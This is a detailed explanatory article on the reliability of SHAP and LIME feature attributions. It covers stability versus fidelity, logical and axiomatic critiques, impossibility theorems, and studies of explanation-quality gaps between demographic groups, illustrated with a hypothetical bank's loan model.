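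An interval reflects only the sources of variation used to calculate it. BayesSHAP's intervals describe sampling error for one model with one encoding of the data. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) addresses variation from retraining. It calculates intervals for tree models without retraining them, then compares the widths with the variation across 100 models trained on resampled data. Neither kind of interval would reconcile LIME with SHAP, because the two methods estimate different quantities.

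It is also easy to make explanations repeatable without improving them. Patel notes that a method that gave everyone the same explanation would be perfectly stable. A bank can fix the random seed to get identical output, but the explanation still depends on one arbitrary draw. It can also summarise the background data with K-means, which replaces the data with a small set of typical cases. Hwang and colleagues found that this made runs nearly identical. For a decision tree trained on the Give Me Some Credit data, however, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full background in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for ordinary random samples. Visani and colleagues warn that LIME's explanations can be consistent from run to run and still match the model poorly.

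## Can a stable explanation still be wrong about the model?

A stable explanation can still be wrong about the model. Exact SHAP values with fixed background data are the same on every run, but they can be nonzero for a feature that made no difference to an applicant's outcome, or zero for the feature that determined it.

Stability and fidelity can conflict. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows, with a computer-checked proof in Lean, that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose a bank retrains its model, and the old and new versions are equally accurate but rely on two correlated features in opposite orders. A faithful ranking has to change with the model, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one version. The analyst can avoid both problems only by leaving the two features unranked, which makes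 the ranking incomplete.

Critics have also found faults in exact explanations of a single, fixed model, which sampling and retraining cannot have caused. These faults can be unintentional, but developers can also deliberately build models whose LIME and SHAP explanations hide what the models rely on.

### What the axioms leave out

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, a 2020 paper by Kumar and colleagues, argues that Shapley's axioms do not deliver what people mean by importance. One of its examples adds a redundant feature to the data. Suppose the bank also records whether an applicant has an old account, and the answer always matches her credit history. For the applicant with a high income and a long history, the conditional rule gives:

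| Features listed | Income | Credit history | Old account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.225 | 0.125 | – |
| Three | 0.233 | 0.058 | 0.058 |

Her score is the same in both rows, but history's attribution has more than halved, and the two matching columns together get 0.117 instead of 0.125. Kumar and colleagues point out that if one column were a sensitive feature such as sex and the other a perfect proxy for it, two fairness audits of the same model would produce different figures.

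They also question additivity, the axiom that rules out other ways of dividing the total. Without it, an analyst could give an equal share to every feature that has any effect. That would be useless for a linear model with unequal coefficients, yet Shapley's own rule gives equal shares when a model multiplies its inputs, provided the inputs are independent and average zero. For example, if the model's output is $x_1x_2$ and a case has $x_1 = 10$ and $x_2 = 0.1$, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. But adding 1 to the first feature would raise the output to 1.1, while adding 1 to the second would raise it to 11.

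A defender of SHAP can reply that 0.5 each is a fair division because, relative to the average, neither factor has any effect without the other. This seems correct, but it defends SHAP as a way of dividing up a result, and many users want to know which input the output is most sensitive to. Fair division and sensitivity give the same answer only for simple models. Kumar and colleagues accept that, for a linear model with independent features, SHAP's attributions match the usual idea of importance.

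### Features that could not have changed the outcome

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) judges SHAP by a logical definition of feature relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the applicant's values guarantees the model's decision, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if dropping any one feature would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

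The example has four yes/no features, with all 16 combinations equally likely. Suppose a bank flags an application for a manual check if the applicant is new to the bank and exactly one of three documents is missing. A new applicant supplies all three documents, so the bank doesn't flag her. Supplying all three guarantees this whether or not she is new, but supplying any two would not. The three documents are therefore relevant, and being new is irrelevant.

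SHAP gives each document −0.120 and being new +0.172, so the irrelevant feature has the largest attribution. That figure is the average of four changes, one for each place that being new can take in the order:

| Documents already known | Chance of a flag | Chance once "new" is known | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1875 | 0.375 | +0.1875 |
| One | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| Two | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
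| Three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Being new does make a flag more likely for someone whose documents are partly unknown. But only the last row describes this applicant as she is, and in that row being new makes no difference.

To see how common such results are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked every non-constant function of four yes/no features. Each function has 16 possible cases. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at least one case for 62% of the functions, but in only about 10% of all cases. An irrelevant feature had the largest attribution in 0.16% of cases. Most of these functions are arbitrary tables of outputs, unlike any model a bank would use. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones with any number of yes/no features, but the proof doesn't show how often this happens in trained models.

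A relevant feature can also get a Shapley value of exactly zero, as *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes/no features. The model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1. Otherwise it outputs 1.5 if the second feature is 1 and −0.5 if it is 0. When both features are 1, the first alone guarantees the output. But learning the first feature raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1 if the second is still unknown, and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if the second is already known. These changes cancel, so the first feature gets zero and the second gets 0.25. Létoffé and colleagues construct similar failures in models with continuous inputs and outputs, including some whose output never jumps.

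In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), the same three researchers blame the payoffs and not Shapley's rule. Their repair makes a set of features worth 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. In the flagging example, each document then gets 1/3 and being new gets zero. For the bank's lending decisions with a threshold of 0.6, the repaired values are:

| Income | Credit history | Decision | Income's value | Credit history's value |
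|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Short | Refused | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Low | Long | Refused | 1 | 0 |
| High | Short | Refused | 0 | 1 |
| High | Long | Approved | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The middle rows are good explanations because each identifies the one fact that was enough for a refusal. But the top and bottom rows have the same values, even though either fact alone was enough to refuse the first applicant and the last applicant needed both to be approved. The repair also works badly for scores. If any change in the score counts, both features get 1/2 for every applicant. The analyst can ignore small changes, but then has to choose a cutoff.

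Checking for guarantees can be slow too. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that counting the minimal sufficient sets of each size is intractable for nearly all interesting classifiers. For complex models, the paper's software, nuSHAP, avoids this problem by checking guarantees only against a sample of cases, which can be the training data. If nobody else in that data has an applicant's exact income, her income alone will seem to guarantee the decision she received.

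Létoffé and colleagues compared the leading features from nuSHAP and SHAP on ten tabular datasets and one of handwritten digits. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the same ranking, average agreement was 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers, below 0.4 for the Adult census data and about zero for the digits. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation between the two tools is too strong, given the iris result. They also treat their own definition as the standard, so the test shows that the choice of payoff matters but not which choice is better.

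*Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) reports an error that is harder to dispute. On average, 47% of the features SHAP marked as relevant had only zero-weight connections to the network's hidden layer, so they could not affect its output. Exact interventional SHAP values for these features would be zero, so the error probably comes from poor estimation and is not evidence against the theory behind SHAP.

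The main objection to the logical critique is that relevance is only one notion of importance. Amoukou and Brunel, who also criticize SHAP, say importance has no ground truth because it has several definitions. Logical relevance suits someone who asks what was enough to produce a decision, but it is less useful to a developer who wants to know what usually pushes scores up or down.

Létoffé and colleagues quote another defence of SHAP, based on its record in scientific discovery and its more than 34,000 citations. They answer that popularity can't establish rigour, and they want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. Reassessment is reasonable for claims about what decided a particular case, but their examples give less reason to doubt a finding about a feature's average influence over thousands of cases.

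### Can SHAP predict the effect of a small change?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether someone who sees only the attributions can tell how the output would respond to a small change in one feature. Suppose income is the only feature, the background consists of three people who earn 20,000, 50,000 and 80,000, and an applicant earns 50,000. The SHAP value for her income is then her score minus the average score of the three. The table compares three possible models.

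| Model | Score at 20,000 | At 45,000 | At 50,000 | At 55,000 | At 80,000 | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.80 | −0.10 |

A small raise would help her under model A and hurt her under model B, but SHAP attributes +0.10 to her income in both cases. Small changes in her income have the same effect under models A and C, but the SHAP attributions differ in sign. This happens because SHAP's attributions depend on the model's scores at incomes far from hers.

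The theorem extends this to many features under three conditions:

- The attributions add up to the score minus the baseline. Also, if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP meets both requirements.
- Some of the background data lies outside the range of values that the question is about.
- The type of model is flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough.

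Under these conditions, any rule for reading an answer from the attribution satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

When a rule is used to judge whether a raise would help, sensitivity is the chance of a yes if the raise would help, and specificity is the chance of a no if it wouldn't. Both refer to the model on which the rule does worst. A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

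This rules out a guarantee, but it does not mean that SHAP is wrong half the time, since the models banks train may not be worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the problem extends beyond worst cases. First, they analysed the models $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. If the background average of $x^n$ is between 0.5 and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of these models.

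They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test cases per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They tested whether attributions could predict which direction of change raised the output, and which features the output was most sensitive to. SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and the gradient (the slope of the output at the case itself) did much better on some tabular data but no better than guessing on images.

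SHAP did poorly on direction partly because the test treated a positive attribution as a reason to increase the feature. But even in a linear model, if a feature's value is below average and its attribution is positive, increasing the feature would lower the output. If cases are spread evenly around the average, this interpretation would be wrong about half the time, even on a model that SHAP describes perfectly. The theorem avoids this problem because it covers every way of interpreting the attribution.

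The theorem has several exceptions. It doesn't apply to linear models, because they are not flexible enough to meet its third condition. The gradient is reliable for very small changes but not for larger ones. The theorem also doesn't apply if all the background cases are close to the applicant, but SHAP then explains only how she differs from people much like her. LIME is exempt because its coefficients need not add up to a set total. However, its better results came from a version that samples close to the case, which the standard package for tabular data does not do.

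The most dependable approach is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, if there is a limit to how steeply the model's output can change, enough runs will detect any change above a chosen size with a probability as close to 1 as the analyst wants. The number of runs needed rises quickly when several features can change together. In their example with ten features, 90% sensitivity takes about 20,000 runs. For one applicant and one feature, a few runs may be enough.

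### Models that switch between formulas

Amoukou and Brunel's model with two linear formulas allows a more specific test, because we know which features it used in each case. The model adds features 1 and 2 if a switch feature is zero or negative, and features 3 and 4 if it is positive. All the features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the interventional and conditional rules give the same result.

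When the switch is negative, SHAP gives features 1 and 2 three-quarters of their values and features 3 and 4 a quarter of theirs. Half the time, SHAP adds feature 3 before the switch, when there is still a 50% chance that feature 3 will count. For one case with an output of 0.3, this gives:

| Feature | Value | Used in this case? | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.075 |
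| 3 | 0.9 | No | 0.225 |
| 4 | −0.8 | No | −0.200 |
| Switch | Negative | Chooses the formula | 0.050 |

The two unused features have the largest attributions. Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version of this result for models made of linear pieces on rectangular regions. For LIME, they have only experiments.

Their alternative, R-LOCO, measures how much the prediction error for each case grows without a given feature. It then groups cases with similar results and gives every member of a group the group's average. Leaving the switch aside, they counted how many of the features used in each case appeared among the top-ranked ones:

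| Model | SHAP | LIME | R-LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two linear formulas | 41% | 53% | 97% |
| With squares and square roots | 30% | 43% | 86% |
| With products of features | 44% | 44% | 67% |

With weights of three-quarters and one-quarter, ranking exact SHAP values by size should find about 80% of the features the first model uses, but the experiment found only 41%. The experiment therefore seems to overstate how often SHAP fails on that model, although the example above shows that it can fail.

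R-LOCO also did well on real data. Amoukou and Brunel set each method's top-ranked features to zero and measured the damage to an XGBoost model's predictions. On a diabetes dataset, zeroing the features R-LOCO ranked highest did more damage than zeroing those chosen by the other methods, but on California house prices this held only for the top three features. R-LOCO also leaves out information that an applicant might want, since everyone in a group gets the same explanation and the values show how much a feature matters but not whether it helped or hurt. The guarantee that R-LOCO ignores the unused formula holds only if no group mixes cases from different formulas. With the model $x_2 \cdot \text{sgn}(x_1)$, which reverses the sign of $x_2$ when $x_1$ is negative, the basic version can't distinguish the two kinds of case.

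One could defend giving feature 3 some credit, because SHAP explains the difference from an average case, and half of all cases use the other formula. As with the product of two inputs, the attribution describes this person's case relative to the whole population, rather than listing the terms that the model added up for this person.

### Why an attribution is neither an effect nor advice

A positive attribution does not mean that increasing the feature would raise the score, though people often read it that way. Kumar and colleagues give a one-feature counterexample, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone with $x = 1$ scores 2 and the average score is 0, so SHAP gives the feature +2. But 2 is the highest possible score, and any change to $x$ would lower it.

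A Shapley value of zero is just as easy to misread. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that the rules on who could join had no effect on the relative risk of death. In the two-feature example of Létoffé and colleagues, the first feature has a Shapley value of zero, but changing it from 1 to 0 would raise the output from 1 to 1.5.

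Even with a more useful comparison, SHAP attributions don't show how much changing one feature would change the score. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant with a low income and a short history, who scores 0.2, and SHAP compares her with an approved applicant with a high income and a long history, who scores 0.8. SHAP gives her income −0.4 and her history −0.2. She might conclude that a long history would add 0.2 to her score, but it would add only 0.1 if her income stayed low. A high income alone would add 0.3, not the 0.4 SHAP assigns, and leave her at 0.5, below the threshold of 0.6. She needs both changes. The attributions differ from these individual effects because SHAP averages each feature's effect over the orders in which the features could be changed.

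Even the correct effect of a change on an applicant's score describes only the model. Joining a relative's old account could make her credit history look longer and raise her score, but she might be no more likely to repay. To estimate how a change would affect real outcomes such as repayment, an analyst needs causal evidence that neither the model nor its attributions contain.

For advice about the decision itself, Kumar and colleagues point to methods that search for changes that would improve the outcome, including some that consider only features a person can change.

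## Are explanations less accurate for some demographic groups?

Explanations of some models are less accurate for one demographic group than for another. Measured differences range from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points. An early study, *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), checked whether surrogates match the black box equally often for each group, and found no gap for SHAP in its standard form. Another early study, *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022), compared the fidelity, stability and other properties of six explanation methods, and found gaps for SHAP more often than for LIME.

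### How to measure a fidelity gap

One of Balagopalan and colleagues' measures of fidelity is the share of cases in which the surrogate and the black box give the same decision. The loan model shows how this share can differ between groups. Suppose the bank approves everyone who scores 0.52 or more. With the package's default settings, LIME's surrogates give these predictions:

| Income | Credit history | Model's score | LIME's prediction | Same decision? | Share of women | Share of men |
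|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Short | 0.20 | 0.17 | Yes | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Low | Long | 0.30 | 0.33 | Yes | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| High | Short | 0.50 | 0.53 | No | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| High | Long | 0.80 | 0.77 | Yes | 12.5% | 37.5% |

Fidelity is 62.5% for women and 87.5% for men. LIME doesn't use sex here, and its errors are the same size for all four kinds of applicant. Fidelity is lower for women because more of them score just below the threshold, where a small error changes the decision. With a threshold of 0.6, fidelity would be 100% for both.

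Balagopalan and colleagues define two gaps. If $F$ is the overall fidelity, $F_j$ is the fidelity for group $j$ and $G$ is the number of groups, then

$$\Delta_{\max} = \max_j\,(F - F_j), \qquad \Delta_{\text{mean}} = \frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{j<k}|F_j - F_k|$$

The maximum gap is how far fidelity for the worst-served group falls below overall fidelity. The mean gap is the average difference in fidelity between pairs of groups. In the example, overall fidelity is 75%, so the maximum gap is 12.5 points. The mean gap is 25 points. A large group with poor explanations lowers overall fidelity, which can make the maximum gap look small.

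They also calculated gaps in AUROC and signed error. AUROC measures how well the surrogate's scores separate the black box's positive decisions from its negative ones. Signed error is the surrogate's prediction minus the black box's output.

### Gaps on four datasets

The study used four datasets, each with one protected attribute:

- **Adult:** whether each of 48,842 people earns more than $50,000, compared by sex.
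- **Law school:** whether each of 20,427 students passes the bar exam, compared across five racial groups.
- **Intensive care:** whether each of 21,139 patients dies, compared by sex.
- **Recidivism:** whether each of 6,150 defendants reoffends, compared across two racial groups.

For each dataset, Balagopalan and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer, leaving out the protected attribute. They explained both models with LIME, SHAP and two global surrogates. The surrogates were a small decision tree and a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. They ran everything five times. The table shows LIME's average gaps in percentage points.

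| Dataset | Black box | Maximum gap, decisions | Mean gap, decisions | Mean gap, AUROC | Mean gap, signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Adult | Neural network | 6.9 | 20.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Law school | Logistic regression | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Law school | Neural network | 21.4 | 12.2 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| Intensive care | Logistic regression | 0.4 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
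| Intensive care | Neural network | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Recidivism | Logistic regression | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Recidivism | Neural network | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The gaps for logistic regression were mostly small, probably because logistic regression is close to the linear formula that LIME fits. The large gaps came from the neural networks on the Adult and law school data.

The law school result depends heavily on how the team trained the network. About 95% of the students passed the bar, so the team repeated the records of those who failed until these records made up half the training data. Without this step, the mean gap was 2.9 points instead of 12.2, presumably because a network that predicts a pass for almost everyone is easy to imitate for every group.

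The global surrogates had smaller gaps. The largest maximum gaps were 13.5 points for the additive model and 11.5 for the tree, both for the law school network. No other combination of surrogate and classifier exceeded 3.7 points.

The study's detailed results are more mixed than the MIT News article about it, *In bias we trust?*, which reports that explanations are often significantly worse for minoritized groups. Across the 16 combinations of dataset, black box and global surrogate, the group with the worst explanations was the largest group seven times, the smallest six times and one in between three times.

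On the Adult data, LIME's explanations seem to have been less accurate for men than for women. With two groups, the maximum gap equals the mean gap multiplied by the share of the data from the group with more accurate explanations. For the neural network, the maximum gap (6.9) is about a third of the mean gap (20.6). Women are about a third of the people in the Adult data, so they are probably the group with more accurate explanations.

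Balagopalan and colleagues report that many gaps are significantly greater than zero, but their test is weak. The mean gap averages absolute differences, so it can't be negative. With five runs, the test gives a p-value of 0.03 whenever all five gaps are positive, which would nearly always happen even if they had divided people into groups at random. The runs also seem to have shared test cases, since the logistic regression's accuracy was practically identical in all five runs on three of the datasets.

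The size of a gap is therefore more informative than its p-value. If a surrogate matched the black box for 95% of patients of each sex, an intensive care test set of about 2,100 patients would still typically show a gap of about 0.8 percentage points by chance, not much less than the measured 1.1 and 1.4. Chance cannot explain a gap of 20.6 points among nearly 4,900 people in the Adult test set.

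### Can a surrogate hide discrimination?

An auditor might use a surrogate's predictions to estimate the black box's demographic parity gap. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the estimate is off by exactly the difference between the groups' average signed errors:

$$P_E = P_B + (\bar e_{\text{men}} - \bar e_{\text{women}})$$

Here $P_B$ is the black box's average output for men minus its average output for women, and $P_E$ is the same difference for the surrogate. Each $\bar e$ is a group's average signed error.

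The surrogate's prediction is the black box's output plus an error, so a group's average prediction is its average output plus its average error. Subtracting the women's average from the men's gives the formula. This is an arithmetic identity, so it holds however inaccurate the surrogate is.

For example, suppose a model's average score is 0.60 for men and 0.40 for women. If the surrogate understates men's scores by 0.05 and overstates women's by 0.05, its averages are 0.55 and 0.45, so it shows a gap of 0.10 instead of the true 0.20. If it overstated everyone's score by 0.05, the gap would still be 0.20.

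Many measures of fidelity ignore the direction of errors, which matters here. If every individual error in the first case is 0.05 in size, the surrogate is equally accurate for women and men but understates the disparity by half. An auditor who checks only the size of the errors would miss this.

The formula applies to both scores and decisions, but the results can differ. In the loan example with a threshold of 0.52, LIME's errors of +0.03 and −0.03 cancel out within each sex, so its surrogates reproduce the 0.10 gap in average scores exactly. But the model approves 12.5% of women and 37.5% of men, a 25-point gap, while the surrogates would approve 50% of each group.

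The Adult network has a similar pattern. LIME's fidelity in decisions differed between the sexes by 20.6 points, but its average signed error differed by only 0.8. Its predictions would therefore give nearly the right gap between men's and women's average scores. They could still misstate the gap in decisions if most of the mismatched decisions went in the same direction.

### Retraining and debiasing

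Balagopalan and colleagues tried to shrink LIME's gaps between groups with a method called Just Train Twice. It fits the surrogate as usual, finds the perturbations for which the surrogate gives the wrong decision, and fits it again with more weight on those. This reduced the AUROC gaps for the neural networks on three datasets, but not on the recidivism data. The improvement was statistically significant only on Adult, at the 10% level, and gaps of one to two points remained.

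For the decision tree surrogate, repeating records from the smaller groups until all groups were the same size mostly made little difference, but it considerably widened the gap for the logistic regression on the intensive care data. Balancing the groups in the black box's training data also had uneven effects. For the neural networks, LIME's mean gap in decisions fell from 12.2 to 6.7 points on the law school data, barely changed on Adult (20.6 to 19.1), and rose from 2.4 to 4.6 on the recidivism data.

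They also tested whether a fairer black box would have smaller fidelity gaps. They used adversarial debiasing, which trains a second model to predict the protected attribute from the black box's predictions and the true outcomes, and trains the black box to make the second model less accurate. On the law school data, the black-box network's demographic parity gap fell from 14 to 9 points, and the tree surrogate's mean fidelity gap fell from 7.4 to 0.8.

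This comparison overstates the benefit of debiasing. The team trained the debiased network without repeating the records of students who failed the bar, and an ordinary network trained that way had a gap of 3.9. The debiased network also predicted poorly, with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.83 for the original. On the intensive care data, the tree's gap fell only from 2.0 to 1.6.

Another test used only ten intensive care features that carried almost no information about sex. The global surrogates' gaps in decisions fell to between 0 and 0.6 points, but one tree still had an AUROC gap of 6.6. Later studies examine possible causes and remedies more systematically.

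### The simulated admissions officer

To estimate the effect of fidelity gaps on decisions, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer who sees the black box's prediction and an explanation of it. No real people took part. They assumed the following chances that the officer would make the right decision:

| Black box's prediction | With a faithful explanation | With an unfaithful explanation |
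|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 90% |
| Wrong | 65.0% | 68% |

The figures for faithful explanations come from an earlier experiment in which people judged the sentiment of beer reviews with help from LIME. Balagopalan and colleagues justify the other two figures mainly as reasonable assumptions. An unfaithful explanation might make the officer doubt a correct prediction, but it might also reveal that a prediction is wrong.

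Balagopalan and colleagues set average fidelity at 85% and varied each sex's fidelity by up to 15 points, so that at the extreme one sex had 100% and the other 70%. If the black box is right 95% of the time, a faithful explanation improves the officer's accuracy by $0.95 \times 2.8 - 0.05 \times 3.0$, or about 2.5 points. A 30-point gap in fidelity therefore produces a gap of about 0.8 points in correct decisions. They estimate that among 60,000 applicants a year, this gap would cause more than 200 wrong decisions.

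Krzysztof Gajos, a Harvard computer scientist who was not involved in the study, put the difference at around one point and told MIT News that the cumulative effects of such small differences can change lives. That may be true, but the simulation does not show that real officers would make these errors, because its assumptions guarantee that the sex with less faithful explanations gets worse decisions whenever the black box is right more than about 52% of the time. Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are strong and call for studies with real users.

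### Five measures of explanation quality

Dai and colleagues compared groups on five measures:

- **Ground-truth fidelity** is the share of the explanation's top five features that are also among the five with the largest weights in the model. They could calculate it only for logistic regression.
- **Prediction-gap fidelity** is $E\,|h(x)-h(\tilde x)|$, where $h$ is the predicted probability and $\tilde x$ is a copy of the case with a little noise added to every feature outside the top five. A large value suggests that the explanation missed something important.
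- **Instability** is the total change in the attributions after adding noise to all the features.
- **Inconsistency** is the total change between runs, so a low value means good repeatability.
- **Complexity** is the number of features with an attribution above 0.01. The paper discusses it under the name sparsity.

Dai and colleagues point out that a difference in sparsity is not necessarily a fault, because the model may really use more features for one group.

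They compared women with men in the German credit data and a dataset of Portuguese students, and compared racial groups in COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a three-layer neural network. They explained both models with LIME, SHAP, another surrogate method called MAPLE, and three methods that use the model's gradients.

They repeated this for five random splits of the data into training and test cases. In each split, they averaged every measure within each group. They then tested whether one group's five averages tended to be higher than the other's.

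| Measure | Comparisons | Significant at the 5% level | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth fidelity | 18 | 2 | 11.1% |
| Prediction-gap fidelity | 36 | 11 | 30.6% |
| Stability | 36 | 5 | 13.9% |
| Repeatability | 36 | 1 | 2.8% |
| Sparsity | 36 | 11 | 30.6% |
| All | 162 | 30 | 18.5% |

Seven of the 11 significant differences in prediction-gap fidelity came from neural networks. Integrated Gradients, a gradient method, had significant differences in 33.3% of its 27 comparisons, followed by SHAP at 29.6%, LIME at 11.1% and MAPLE at 3.7%. The published p-values include a twelfth significant sparsity result, for SHAP, that the paper's count leaves out. Counting it would tie SHAP with Integrated Gradients.

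### How many of the differences are due to chance?

If there were no real differences between the groups, the 162 tests would produce about five false positives. This is lower than the eight or so expected at the 5% level because a test on two sets of five averages can produce only certain p-values, and the highest one below 0.05 is 0.032.

The lowest possible exact p-value is 0.008, which occurs when every average for one group is higher than every average for the other. The strictest common correction for 162 tests requires a p-value below about 0.0003, so no difference, however large, could have passed it. Dai and colleagues would have needed at least eight splits to get a p-value that low.

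Even so, chance alone probably doesn't explain the results. If the tests were independent, chance would produce the lowest possible p-value about once, but it appeared 16 times. A more lenient correction, which aims to limit false findings to a tenth of those reported, would keep 27 results.

These calculations overstate the evidence because the tests were not independent. Dai and colleagues used the same people for every method, and some of the methods work in similar ways. One chance difference between the women and men in the German data could therefore affect many comparisons. New random splits do not fix this, because they reuse the same 1,000 people.

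Some of the differences may also be too small to matter. The only significant difference in repeatability was for LIME on the German data, where explanations hardly varied between runs for either sex.

### Why the two studies disagree about SHAP

Balagopalan and colleagues added each person's SHAP attributions to the baseline and compared the total with the black box's output. SHAP's local accuracy property guarantees that the two match, so its fidelity was 100% for every group. This equal fidelity is therefore not evidence that SHAP explains decisions about women and men equally well.

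Gaps appeared once they limited the number of features in the explanation. The loan model shows why. Suppose the bank reports only income's SHAP attribution, which is the larger of the two for every applicant:

| Income | Credit history | Score | Baseline plus income's attribution | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Short | 0.20 | 0.275 | +0.075 |
| Low | Long | 0.30 | 0.225 | −0.075 |
| High | Short | 0.50 | 0.625 | +0.125 |
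| High | Long | 0.80 | 0.675 | −0.125 |

The shortened explanation overstates the score of everyone with a short history, and three-quarters of the women have one. On average, it overstates women's scores by 0.05 and understates men's by 0.05. Both groups then average 0.45, so the true gap of 0.10 disappears. A bank that gives applicants only their top few reasons could create this problem even though the full SHAP explanation has no error. LIME's accuracy gaps between groups also tended to grow when Balagopalan and colleagues used fewer features.

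Dai and colleagues tested whether an explanation's top five features included the ones that mattered most to the model, judged either by the model's weights or by its response to small amounts of noise. They did not test whether the attributions add up to the prediction. SHAP had significant group differences in four of its nine fidelity comparisons, and LIME in one. This doesn't show that LIME was more accurate, since a method that is equally poor for both groups has no gap.

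Prediction-gap fidelity also partly measures the model itself. If a model responds more steeply to every feature for one group, noise will change that group's predictions more, whichever five features the explanation selects. There are signs of this in the results for the neural network trained on the student data, where all six methods had p-values between 0.016 and 0.056. When such different methods show similar evidence of a gap, the model or the data is a more likely cause than a fault in SHAP.

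Such comparisons have since become fairly standard. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a public toolkit for testing explanation methods, measures differences in explanation quality between majority and minority groups.

### Evidence from text and images

Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, found more frequent gaps in language models. They tested LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods on five models, using seven measures of faithfulness, complexity and robustness. Of 5,040 results, 72.4% differed significantly between male and female texts, compared with the 5% that chance would produce. In 54.8%, the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, which statisticians usually consider a small effect.

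Much of this evidence comes from a dataset of paired sentences that differ only in words such as "he" and "she", where the model's task is to identify the gender. Any difference in explanation accuracy between women and men is therefore also a difference between the model's two classes, and a similar difference might appear between any two classes.

Gaps were less common when Dhaini and colleagues converted COMPAS records to text and had the models predict reoffending. On two standard measures of faithfulness, based on how much the prediction changes when words are removed, 63% of the COMPAS results still differed significantly between groups. On two versions that only partly mask the words, fewer than 40% did. Different explanation methods applied to the same model often showed faithfulness gaps in the same direction, which again suggests that the model was partly responsible.

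*Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026) examined models that detect diabetic eye disease from images. The models' accuracy varied between ethnic groups, but the maps showing which parts of an image influenced the prediction were much alike. The study did not use LIME or SHAP, and it compared the maps with one another, so they could have been equally unfaithful for every group. It also included only images that the model had classified correctly, although an explanation is perhaps most useful when the model is wrong.

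Companies may also use a language model to turn SHAP's numbers into a written explanation, which can be less accurate for some groups even if the numbers are exact. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models write such explanations for 400 people with unfavourable predictions about credit, work or education. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found 19 significant disparities in faithfulness, some between groups and some between versions of the prompt. The two most faithful models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed none.

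One of the largest disparities arose in much the same way as the gap in the loan example. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini wrote that it counted against them in 37 of 39 cases. About 53% of the women had this much experience, compared with 26% of the men. As a result, GPT-4o mini correctly stated whether the most important feature counted for or against the person in 37% of women's cases and 70% of men's.

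## What causes these differences, and can they be removed?

A gap in explanation quality can come from the training data, the model or the explanation method. The 2022 audits relied mainly on real datasets, where all three causes are mixed, so they could find gaps but had trouble tracing them to a cause. Mhasawade and colleagues instead generated artificial data and introduced one fault at a time.

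### Four faults in the training data

In the bank's case, the faults would look like this:

- **Small sample:** only 5% of the borrowers in the training data are women.
- **Covariate shift:** the women in the training data differ from the women who now apply. For example, the bank used to lend only to women with high incomes, so the model has never seen a woman with a low one. Income predicts repayment equally well for both sexes.
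- **Concept shift:** the same fact predicts repayment differently for women and men. A long credit history might be a good sign for men but a bad one for women, if most women with long histories have old joint debts.
- **Omitted variable:** the bank doesn't record savings, which affect repayment directly.

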